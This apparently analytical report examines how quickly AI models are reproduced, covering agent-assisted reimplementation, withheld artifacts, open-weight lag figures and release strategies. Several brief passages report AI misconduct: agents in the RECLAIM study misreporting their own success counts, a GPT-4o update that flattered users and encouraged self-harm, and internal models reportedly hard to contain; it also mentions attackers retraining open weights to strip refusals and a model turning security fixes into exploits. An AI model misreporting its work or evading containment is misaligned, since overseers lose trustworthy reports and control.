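### What changes for people without engineers

Programming now takes much less human work when there is something to check the new code against. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner reports that one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to Rust in 11 days. This is more like porting a model than reimplementing one from a paper alone, which was the task RECLAIM's agents did worst on.

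Still, trying to rebuild a paper's method now costs little. In 2025, a 12-hour attempt with o1 cost about $400 in API fees. The attempts in RECLAIM cost an average of $12.21, including the chips, or $66 for each success. Only 13 of the 132 attempts without code succeeded. If those 132 attempts cost about the average, each success cost roughly $124, far less than a programmer would charge for weeks of work. A small group can afford to try many papers, or the same paper several times.

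The agents' own reports are a poor guide to which attempts succeeded. In RECLAIM, MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but the auditor confirmed only 10. DeepSeek's model underreported, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27. A second model can do much of the checking if the paper gives a number to aim for. This helps less when someone wants to use the method for a new purpose, because there is no published result to check against. An engineer who notices that part of a program makes no sense is still valuable in those cases.

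None of these experiments tested agents on a large training run. The biggest budget in RECLAIM was 96 H100-hours, or $192 at $2 an hour, while Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model took about 14,000 times as much. Cottier's estimate for a project like GPT-3 implies that replacing every engineer with agents that cost nothing would cut the combined bill for compute and salaries by only about 6%.

Agents could make a bigger difference where skilled people are scarce rather than expensive. A university, a government or a medium-sized company may have chips and data but nobody who has implemented this kind of model before. Agents could help it build one, at least if the model doesn't need thousands of chips. A person with one graphics card gains only working code for a small method, or a way to adapt an open base model as Palmer did.

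Companies that offer agents through an API can refuse to help rebuild a particular method, or ban a customer who tries. Alibaba can't block such uses of Qwen3.8-Max's underlying text model, because it has released the weights. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, which at two bytes each would fill the memory of 60 H100s. Few people without engineers could run it themselves, but they could pay any company willing to host it.

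## What withholding an idea, a description, code, weights or data protects

An AI agent that writes a program in a day helps a follower (anyone trying to match a developer's result) only if the follower was waiting for that program. Often followers were waiting for something else. DALL-E's imitators had code from the first day but lacked captioned pictures, and the volunteers copying GPT-3 had code well before they had chips. How much a developer gains by withholding an artifact depends on how long the artifact takes to replace and on what else the follower has to do in the meantime.

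### What a follower has to replace

If nobody outside a laboratory knows that an approach works, other laboratories have to search for it, and most of what they try will fail. Keeping the idea secret can slow even the richest of them, because they have chips and engineers but don't know which approach to use them on.

Withholding an idea mostly stops protecting it once the developer announces the result, as happened with o1. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), academics working from limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months. Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest help to its imitators, ahead of donated computing and free software.

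A follower who has the idea but no description has to guess at the method and test the guesses, as DeepSeek did with tree search before it found a simpler way to match o1. Wrong guesses waste compute as well as time. A developer also risks more disapproval for withholding the description than for withholding the weights. In a survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 84% of researchers said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model.

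If a paper's code is missing, anyone reimplementing the work has to spend time writing their own. That used to stop people who couldn't program. Agents now help some of them, although the agents that Salunkhe and colleagues tested succeeded far less often on papers without code. How hard it is to replace missing data depends on where the original came from. Anyone with enough patience can collect web pages, but a rival of Naver can't easily collect the posts on Naver's own blogging service. Weights are usually the most expensive to replace, because reproducing them takes a method, a program and data, and then someone has to pay for the training run.

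The delays in this table come from the cases, except for the estimates, which are Cottier's:

| Missing artifact | What a follower must do | Main cost | Stops | Only slows | Case and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Discover that the approach works | Search | Nobody for good | Even the richest laboratories | GPT-3: about 6 months (estimate) |
| Description | Infer the method from hints and experiments | Search, some compute | People who can't afford experiments | Laboratories already doing similar work | o1: 130 days. Jev: 3 weeks to a near match |
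| Code | Write and test the program | Engineering | People with neither programmers nor capable agents | Everyone else | GPT-3: 2 weeks for Meta, 2 months for EleutherAI (estimates) |
| Data | Collect and filter a substitute | Collection | Groups without a comparable source | Groups that can use the open web | DALL-E: under a year to a larger public dataset. GPT-3: 4 weeks for EleutherAI (estimate) |
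| Weights | Train the model again | Compute | Anyone who can't get the chips | Capable actors | AlphaFold 3: 124 days. GPT-2: 189 days. GPT-3: 23 months |

These delays aren't strictly comparable, because developers usually withheld several artifacts at once. The 124 days for AlphaFold 3 include both writing the code and training the model. The 23 months for GPT-3 also include the time before any company chose to share a model of that size.

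### The longest path

A team rebuilding a model can work on several tasks at once, but some tasks have to wait for others. Training, for example, can't start until the team has data. The project takes as long as its longest chain of dependent tasks, which project managers call the critical path. Withholding an artifact adds delay only if replacing it is on that path.

Suppose that writing the code takes 2 weeks, collecting the data takes 12 and the training run takes 4. These numbers are invented. Different people can write code and collect data at the same time, but training needs both, so

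time to rebuild = max(coding, collecting) + training

The developer has already published a description and is deciding what to add to it:

- **Nothing more:** max(2, 12) + 4 = 16 weeks
- **Code:** max(0, 12) + 4 = 16 weeks
- **Data:** max(2, 0) + 4 = 6 weeks
- **Code and data:** max(0, 0) + 4 = 4 weeks

If the developer withholds the data, withholding the code as well adds no delay, because the follower's programmers would finish in week 2 and then wait 10 weeks for the data. Withholding the data adds 10 weeks, raising the total from 6 to 16. If the developer releases the data, the follower has to wait only for the code to be written, so withholding the code adds 2 weeks. A developer therefore can't work out how much delay withholding one artifact adds without knowing what will happen to the others.

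Releasing OpenAI's code for DALL-E would have saved little time, because Phil Wang began an open version on the day of the announcement and nobody outside OpenAI yet had enough captioned pictures to train it. Code would have saved more time with AlphaFold 3, because its training structures came from a public archive and writing and debugging the program took up much more of the time needed to reproduce it.

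The model also casts some doubt on Cottier's estimate in the table that the lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI by two months. By July 2021 the volunteers had working code and were waiting for GPUs, so if they had had the code sooner, they might just have waited longer. The estimate could still be right if working code would have helped them get GPUs from someone else.

The calculation assumes that the follower has enough people to work on separate tasks at the same time. A single programmer who has to do them in turn needs 2 + 12 + 4 = 18 weeks, and would save 2 of them if the developer released the code. Withholding almost any artifact therefore delays a small group, while a large company may be delayed only by the one that takes longest to replace. The delay also depends on what the follower already has. A search company that owns a billion captioned pictures doesn't need to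 collect any, so releasing the code would save it time, but only 2 weeks.

Some tasks are impossible for a particular follower. A student who can't get 1,000 chips won't get them by waiting another month, so the formula doesn't give a useful number here. The student has to wait until somebody else trains and releases the model.

Training comes last and is hard to shorten. Epoch AI points out that even if a company understood a rival's method on the day of release, it would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. DeepSeek avoided most of this with R1 because it already had a suitable base model. A follower without one can skip the most expensive task by using someone else's open base model, as the people imitating Jev did with Qwen.

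Faster programming makes little difference when another step takes longer. If agents cut the coding in the example from 2 weeks to 2 days, the first follower still needs 16 weeks. The follower would save more time by using an agent to collect and filter the data.

### Why releasing weights is different

A person who has the weights doesn't need to repeat any of the work that produced them. By the formula used for GPT-3, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, while running it takes about 2N per token. Training therefore takes as much computation as running the model on 3D tokens. For GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, that is about 900 billion. Chips are less efficient when a model generates text one token at a time, so the true figure would be lower, but most users need only a tiny fraction of it.

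Cottier estimated that the largest deployment of a GPT-3-like model anyone was likely to attempt would require about 20% as much spending on compute as developing the model, with a 90% confidence interval of 10–68%.

A developer can release a model's weights without revealing its best ideas. According to Fortune (2025), the analyst Dylan Patel said before gpt-oss was released that OpenAI had trained it using only publicly known components. Anyone who downloaded the weights benefited from an expensive training run, but could learn little from the architecture about what made OpenAI's private models better.

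Releasing weights is also irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If someone found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but couldn't withdraw the old one. OpenAI acknowledges in the model's documentation that attackers could retrain it to remove its refusals, and that the company couldn't revoke their access.

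The same problem affects people with no bad intentions. As Bengio and colleagues note, products that businesses build on open weights have the original model's flaws, and the model's developer can't make those businesses install a fix.

A developer that withholds a model's weights can release them later, but it can't take them back once they are out. Papers and programs can't be unpublished either, but someone working from a paper still has to find data and chips, so a government, a cloud company or a shortage can slow them down. Someone who has the weights needs only enough hardware to run the model.

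Giving weights only to approved people is a weak compromise. Solaiman warns that researchers share files within their own circles, where the developer can't see it. Meta sent the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them online about a week later. Developers can make copies easier to trace. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes watermarks hidden in the weights and tests that identify an altered copy's base model. People can defeat both methods with some effort, and neither method reverses a leak.

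A developer could instead try to release weights that lack a dangerous ability, for example by leaving hazardous data out of training. According to Casper and colleagues, this has had mixed results, so developers should not rely on it alone to keep an open biological model safe.

Selling access through an API avoids most of these problems, but it lets rivals train on the outputs. They gain much less from these than they would from the weights. In Epoch AI's comparison, DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a test of difficult science questions, while smaller Qwen models trained on its answers scored 62.1% with 32 billion weights and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in compute severalfold without closing it.

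### Hyperparameters, data mixtures and failed attempts

Developers often publish an artifact with pieces missing. Omitting a small detail that affects the training run can delay a follower more than omitting a whole program. In the invented example, a badly chosen step size that ruins one run adds 4 weeks, twice the time needed to write all the code. The follower can reduce this risk by testing settings on small models while colleagues collect the data.

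Cottier estimates that publishing every hyperparameter of a GPT-3-like model saves a follower about 8% of the total compute cost, with a 90% confidence interval of 1–20%. He thinks OpenAI's published values saved EleutherAI about a month on GPT-NeoX-20B, though it could have been anywhere from zero to three months.

DeepSeek's R1 is a good example of what such omissions do. The company published its algorithm, GRPO, and the stages of training, but not the training code. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, reports what happened when they applied plain GRPO to a Qwen base model with 32 billion weights. It solved 30% of the problems on AIME, the mathematics competition, while DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same base. The researchers then made these changes one after another:

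1. They stopped penalising answers that the program had cut off for length, since the reasoning might have been sound. The score rose to 36%.
2. They loosened the upper limit on how far one update could raise a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so unusual ideas spread slowly. The score rose to 38%.
3. They added a penalty that grew gradually as an answer approached the maximum length, which brought the score to 41%.
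4. They gave every token equal weight, where plain GRPO gives every answer equal weight and so dilutes the tokens in long ones. This brought it to 42%.
5. They replaced problems that the model always got right or always got wrong, which teach it nothing under GRPO. The score reached 50%.

The order of the changes affects how much credit each one gets, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it made the same changes. Still, the team passed DeepSeek's score with half as many training steps and published its code and data on 17 March 2025, 56 days after R1's release. The missing details delayed the team by at most eight weeks, and later researchers could download its code and data instead of working out the details themselves.

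Developers tend to name their data sources but leave out the exact mixture and filters. Meta's first LLaMA paper described each of its seven sources in about a paragraph. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to rebuild the dataset from those paragraphs. Meta's paper didn't specify which Common Crawl snapshots Meta had used or how it had trained the classifier that picked out good pages. Weber and colleagues therefore chose five snapshots, trained their own classifier and set its cut-off to keep about as much Common Crawl text as Meta had. Their full dataset came to roughly 1.2 trillion tokens, compared with Meta's 1.4 trillion, and they released it in April 2023, less than two months after Meta's paper.

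Weber and colleagues' model with 7 billion weights scored 4.1 points below Meta's on a broad set of tests. They suspect that differences in the data were partly responsible, but they also had to train on old chips, which required a less stable number format and a smaller step size. The missing details may therefore account for only part of the gap. A fuller description wouldn't have solved every problem. They knew that Meta had used a collection called Books3 and included it at first, but later took it down over copyright.

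Papers rarely report failed attempts, which can be the most expensive part of the work. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. A follower who knew which experiments had failed could skip some of them.

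It's unclear how much followers save by copying what leaders have learned. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent 22.6% and 12.3% of their research compute on final runs. Those shares should be much higher if the companies could copy everything the leaders had learned. Denain and Wu warn that three companies are too few to settle the question, and a company may also run experiments to find something new.

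A developer that wants to help others can publish its training logs, as Meta did with OPT. *The Model Openness Framework* recommends releasing them with the training code. They are also among the easier things for a more cautious developer to withhold, since few readers expect them.

### Solaiman's gradient of release

Solaiman arranges releases in order of how much access outsiders have to the system, and places several of the models in this history:

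| Level | Example at its original release |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Imagen, Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | DALL-E 2 |
| Cloud-based or API | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Models whose training data the developer keeps |
| Fully open | GPT-J, BLOOM |

The gradient is useful for deciding how to control a model, because each step towards openness makes research easier and misuse harder to monitor. It's less useful for predicting how soon somebody will rebuild the model. Imagen is at the closed end, yet Google's paper explained its method in detail. OpenAI's o1 would count as more open because customers could use it, but OpenAI disclosed much less about how to build it.

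Solaiman sorts the parts of a system into access to the model itself, material for studying its risks, and material for replicating it. The last group includes the technical paper, the training code, the settings and the records of the loss during training. A developer could therefore choose a level of access first and then decide separately how much replication material to publish. The groups overlap, since outsiders need the training data both to look for harmful content and to reproduce the model.

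Access to a model can also reveal parts of its description that the developer withheld. OpenAI didn't publish the sizes of the models behind its GPT-3 API, but outsiders inferred them by running EleutherAI's standard tests through the API and comparing the scores with those in OpenAI's paper. A rival can't do this with a model that outsiders can't access at all.

In a later talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) argued that availability differs from practical access. People may be unable to use open weights because they lack the hardware or a convenient interface, while a closed model with a simple website can reach millions, including some who want to do harm. A biologist who had never written a program could use AlphaFold 3's website on the day it opened, but would have needed help to use a file of weights.

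## How much time restraint buys, and against whom

A developer that keeps its weights private can control who uses its model only until somebody releases an equally good one that anyone can download. Several groups now measure this delay, and most of their estimates for language models in 2026 fall between two and seven months.

### Counting the days

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long each major open-weight model lagged behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. He counts the time from the first day people could use a closed model with an equal or higher score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index that puts models from different years on one scale.

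| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

An average lag of four months is compatible with much shorter lags on release day, because after a release the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. If a new open model came out every 120 days, always 64 days behind, the lag would rise from 64 to 184 days between releases and average 124, or about four months.

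Epoch AI's index combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, or 8 points, which is roughly the difference between GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2). Individual scores are quite uncertain. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both OpenAI models.

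Mozilla uses data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task a model can complete about half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. It estimates that open models reach a given task length 4.4 months after closed ones. The task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so in 4.4 months it grows by a factor of

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

The best closed model can handle tasks about 74% longer than the best open one. The length of tasks that open models can handle has grown faster, doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Mozilla notes that the gap resets with each round of releases.

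According to 凤凰网科技, Hugging Face's fall 2026 report puts the lag at two to five months, based on a composite ranking called AI World. On some tasks there is no lag. In one test of web page design, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, beat Claude Fable 5 at less than a tenth of the price per output token.

Hugging Face hosts open models, and Mozilla campaigns for them. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla's chief technology officer has described Mozilla's report as partly advocacy. Still, Hugging Face's and Mozilla's results are both close to Epoch AI's.

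Open models lag further behind the frontier on some of the abilities that matter most for misuse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven. The lag is also longer on tests with secret questions. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, finds, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of eight to ten months on private ones and four to six on public ones. The private figure may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model for a public test or train on its questions by accident.

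### What a matching score leaves out

A model can match another's score without using its method. Moonshot AI may have rebuilt some of Anthropic's techniques, found different ones, trained on the outputs of other companies' models, or done all three. The lag also includes the time followers would need to train a model even if the leader published everything. The lag therefore doesn't measure how much of the delay came from withholding.

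The measured lag also depends on the test. Raschka's 130 days for R1 are counted from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. On the AIME mathematics problems, R1 easily beat o1-preview and matched a version of o1 from 17 December, so by that test it was only about five weeks behind. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration, but a model that scores well on mathematics problems isn't necessarily as useful for everything else.

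The lag also doesn't measure how far open models are from the best model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index in June, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that score. By then, Claude Fable 5 was at 60, and nobody could tell from the 3.4-month lag when an open model would reach that score.

All these methods leave out unreleased models, so they can underestimate or overestimate the lag. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached a given score privately before they released anything, which would make their real lead longer. But rivals also have private models. DeepMind had Gopher for a year before announcing it, so counting from public dates would have overestimated how long DeepMind took to catch up with GPT-3.

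The figures are most informative about people who rely on downloaded models. A large laboratory may wait less, while someone with one graphics card may wait longer because the best open models are too big for it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best closed models within a year.

### Why critics call restraint futile

Sceptics argue that capable actors will rebuild a useful model whatever its developer withholds, so restraint burdens only honest researchers. The AlphaFold 3 case supports this argument better than most, because anyone could download Chai-1 while academics were still waiting for DeepMind's weights.

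The argument is weaker when applied to people who can't train a model. They have to wait until someone who can is willing to release one, which can take much longer than rebuilding it, as it did with GPT-3. Easier reimplementation didn't shorten that wait, because the companies that had caught up kept their weights private.

A single release can end this kind of delay. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the defector problem. Suppose each capable developer has a 90% chance of holding back, and they decide independently. The chance that none releases is 73% with three developers (0.9³) and 35% with ten. In 2019, Hugging Face and AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's schedule for GPT-2, but Salesforce did not. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Amazon have released large models since then, and they have business reasons to continue.

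Researchers often defend publishing by saying that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think they should leave this out of the decision and ask what they would want the whole field to do. That is a reasonable way to choose a norm, since otherwise everyone could use everyone else as an excuse, but it doesn't help a company predict what will happen if it holds back and its competitors don't.

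### What defenders can do with the time

Supporters of restraint reply that a few months can be valuable if defenders use them. Critics of OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 often compared it with computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker first and publish soon after. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who copied GPT-2, told Shevlane and Dafoe that the wait is often only about a month, much shorter than OpenAI's.

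Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the comparison with software flaws holds. In their framework, publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and wouldn't otherwise have had it. It helps defenders if it leads more people to work on a solution, a good solution exists, and that solution is easy to spread. Software flaws often meet all three conditions for helping defenders, since a programmer can write a fix in weeks and automatic updates deliver it to users.

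In other fields, a published flaw can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse will often be more like the locks. Criminals have used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people trusting a familiar voice. Detectors help only partly, because an attacker who has the detector can generate many texts and use only those that pass. The Grover team found that text filtered this way was harder to catch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They count only the effects on security, so a paper that makes misuse worse might still be worth publishing for its scientific or economic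 benefits.

The same conditions determine how useful a delay is. Six months is long enough to fix many flaws in a web browser, but probably not to change how banks and families check who is calling. Delaying the full GPT-2 model did little for defence, partly because most researchers couldn't get it in the meantime.

Cybersecurity is the strongest current case for a delay. If open models are six to seven months behind, a developer can let defenders use its best model to find and fix flaws before attackers can download an equally good one and remove its safeguards. But the defenders have to be quick. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users. A published fix shows an attacker where to look, so openness now carries more risk, even in the field where it seemed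 to favour defence.

### Whether delays add up

Another reply is that a short delay to each result could become a long one over many results. Suppose a dangerous ability needs three discoveries, each of which builds on the one before and takes six months. If three laboratories make one discovery each and publish immediately, the last one finishes after 18 months. If every result takes four months to reach the next laboratory, it finishes after

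6 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 6 = 26 months

The two four-month delays add up to eight months only when laboratories need each other's results. If one laboratory makes all three discoveries, it still finishes after 18 months, and a follower that copies each discovery stays four months behind.

New projects often depend on earlier published work. LAION needed OpenAI's CLIP to choose its pictures, the groups that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 started from AlphaFold 2, and OpenAI built GPT-2 on Google's transformer. Withholding CLIP, AlphaFold 2 or the transformer would probably have slowed much later work, including work that nobody considers dangerous.

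Recent measurements show little sign of accumulating delay. Epoch AI's average delay rose only from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Looking at a longer period, Cloutier and colleagues describe cycles in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model and others work out how it did so, faster each time. Open developers also publish methods that others can use, as DeepSeek did with GRPO, so followers don't depend only on what the leaders release.

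### Partial release

Ovadya and Whittlestone, who set out options for releasing only part of a result, describe how a technique becomes a tool for harm. Attackers first have to notice the technique, then find people who can make it work, and they keep using it only if it benefits them. Each step makes the next easier and is hard to reverse, a pattern Ovadya and Whittlestone call an access ratchet.

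Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in live video. The researchers who developed it kept the code private, and three years later nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. Ovadya and Whittlestone thought the scarcity of engineers made misuse much less likely. AI agents weaken that protection, since they can now write much of the software that an attacker once needed an engineer to build.

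One option is an "evented" release, in which a developer withholds a model until a specific event, such as another group publishing the same technique. This avoids withholding the model after the delay has stopped doing any good. But if rebuilding takes weeks, the event will happen within weeks, and the developer will have to decide quickly whether the copy is comparable. Leahy's copy of GPT-2 seemed comparable at first but turned out to be far worse.

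It's also hard to judge artifacts one at a time. Ovadya and Whittlestone warn that two harmless pieces of research can be dangerous together. Neither CLIP nor a free archive of web pages could generate images, but both were used to build Stable Diffusion's training set.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that developers should think less about which information to publish and more about how people use the finished system. A model's weights are information people can copy and also a tool they can use. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can let people use it without giving them a copy of the weights. The developer can then set rules, watch for abuse, ban customers and withdraw a feature that proves harmful.

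Shevlane thinks partial disclosure is a poor substitute, because people usually learn either too little to use a system or enough to use it however they like. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Anyone who found replacement code online could run the full chatbot and get the same offensive replies. By Shevlane's definition, GPT-2's staged release was also only partial disclosure.

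An interface still leaks information, as the imitations of Jev showed. Shevlane suggests limiting how many requests customers can send, so that they can't train copies on a model's outputs. But Hume needed only about 10,000 requests to infer much of Jev's design, and an ordinary business might send that many in a day. A developer's rules also lose much of their effect once a comparable open model exists, as OpenAI's rules for DALL-E 2 did after Stable Diffusion was released.

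The main political objection is that structured access gives AI companies too much power. Shevlane replies that releasing the weights gives people the freedom to use a model but no say over what others do with it. He adds that the already powerful may benefit most from free access, since an employer can use AI to watch its staff but not the other way round. He suggests that governments or independent bodies set rules to limit the companies' power, though the objection still stands without such rules.

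Researchers outside the companies also need a deeper view of a model than customers do. Shevlane proposes that they send the developer a program that examines the model's internal workings, and that the developer run it and return the results. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends special access for academics under a standard procedure, perhaps run in the United States by NAIRR, a national research programme. It also raises the problem of ensuring that such access doesn't go only to a few well-connected institutions.

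### From private weights to private methods

If outsiders can rebuild a model from its paper, a developer that wants a longer lead has a reason not to publish one. OpenAI described GPT-3 and DALL-E in detail but published no method for o1. Isomorphic Labs published pseudocode for AlphaFold 3 but none for IsoDDE. Easier reimplementation is probably only one cause of this secrecy, because language models also became far more valuable during those years.

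Google DeepMind has also reportedly tightened its vetting of papers. The Financial Times described the changes in April 2025, citing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today. DeepMind blocked some papers, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

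These accounts all draw on the same newspaper report, and DeepMind still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to *Shifting Tides Google DeepMind Reportedly Slows Research Publications to Sharpen Competitive Edge*. DeepMind reportedly slowed publication to protect Google's commercial position, not for safety. A six-month embargo is longer than the average lag of open models, so by the time a paper appears, competitors may already have a model as good as the one the research helped build.

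Hiding the method doesn't guarantee a longer lead, as o1 showed. Keeping the whole idea secret may work better, but a company can't easily sell a product without revealing that the idea works.

A company can avoid that problem by using a model only internally. In November 2026, Mills reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep their most advanced models for internal use instead of releasing them. Mills's sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. One possibility was to share the benefits through products for businesses, science and mathematics, without giving outsiders general access to the models.

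Even keeping a model unreleased wouldn't keep every idea secret. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and every rival learned from Anthropic's announcement that a language model could do this. Nor would it remove the dangers inside the company. Mills's sources said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

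### What outsiders lose

Outsiders can't correct a method that a company doesn't publish. Ligo could find probable mistakes in AlphaFold 3's pseudocode because it was published, and the CogView team could question how OpenAI had weighted captions in training DALL-E because OpenAI's paper gave the weight. Withholding a method hurts universities and small companies most, since a large laboratory can hire a rival's former staff or pay for the experiments needed to work the method out.

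Outsiders can also lose information about safety. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model, and published a six-page version three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks. A developer could publish that kind of information without revealing its training recipe, so protecting a method is a poor reason to omit it.

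Keeping models internal would make the lead hard to measure. Raschka, Epoch AI and Mozilla all rely on tests of publicly available models. If the leading laboratories stopped releasing their best models, open-weight developers would eventually match everything on sale, and the measured lag would fall to zero even if the private lead were growing.
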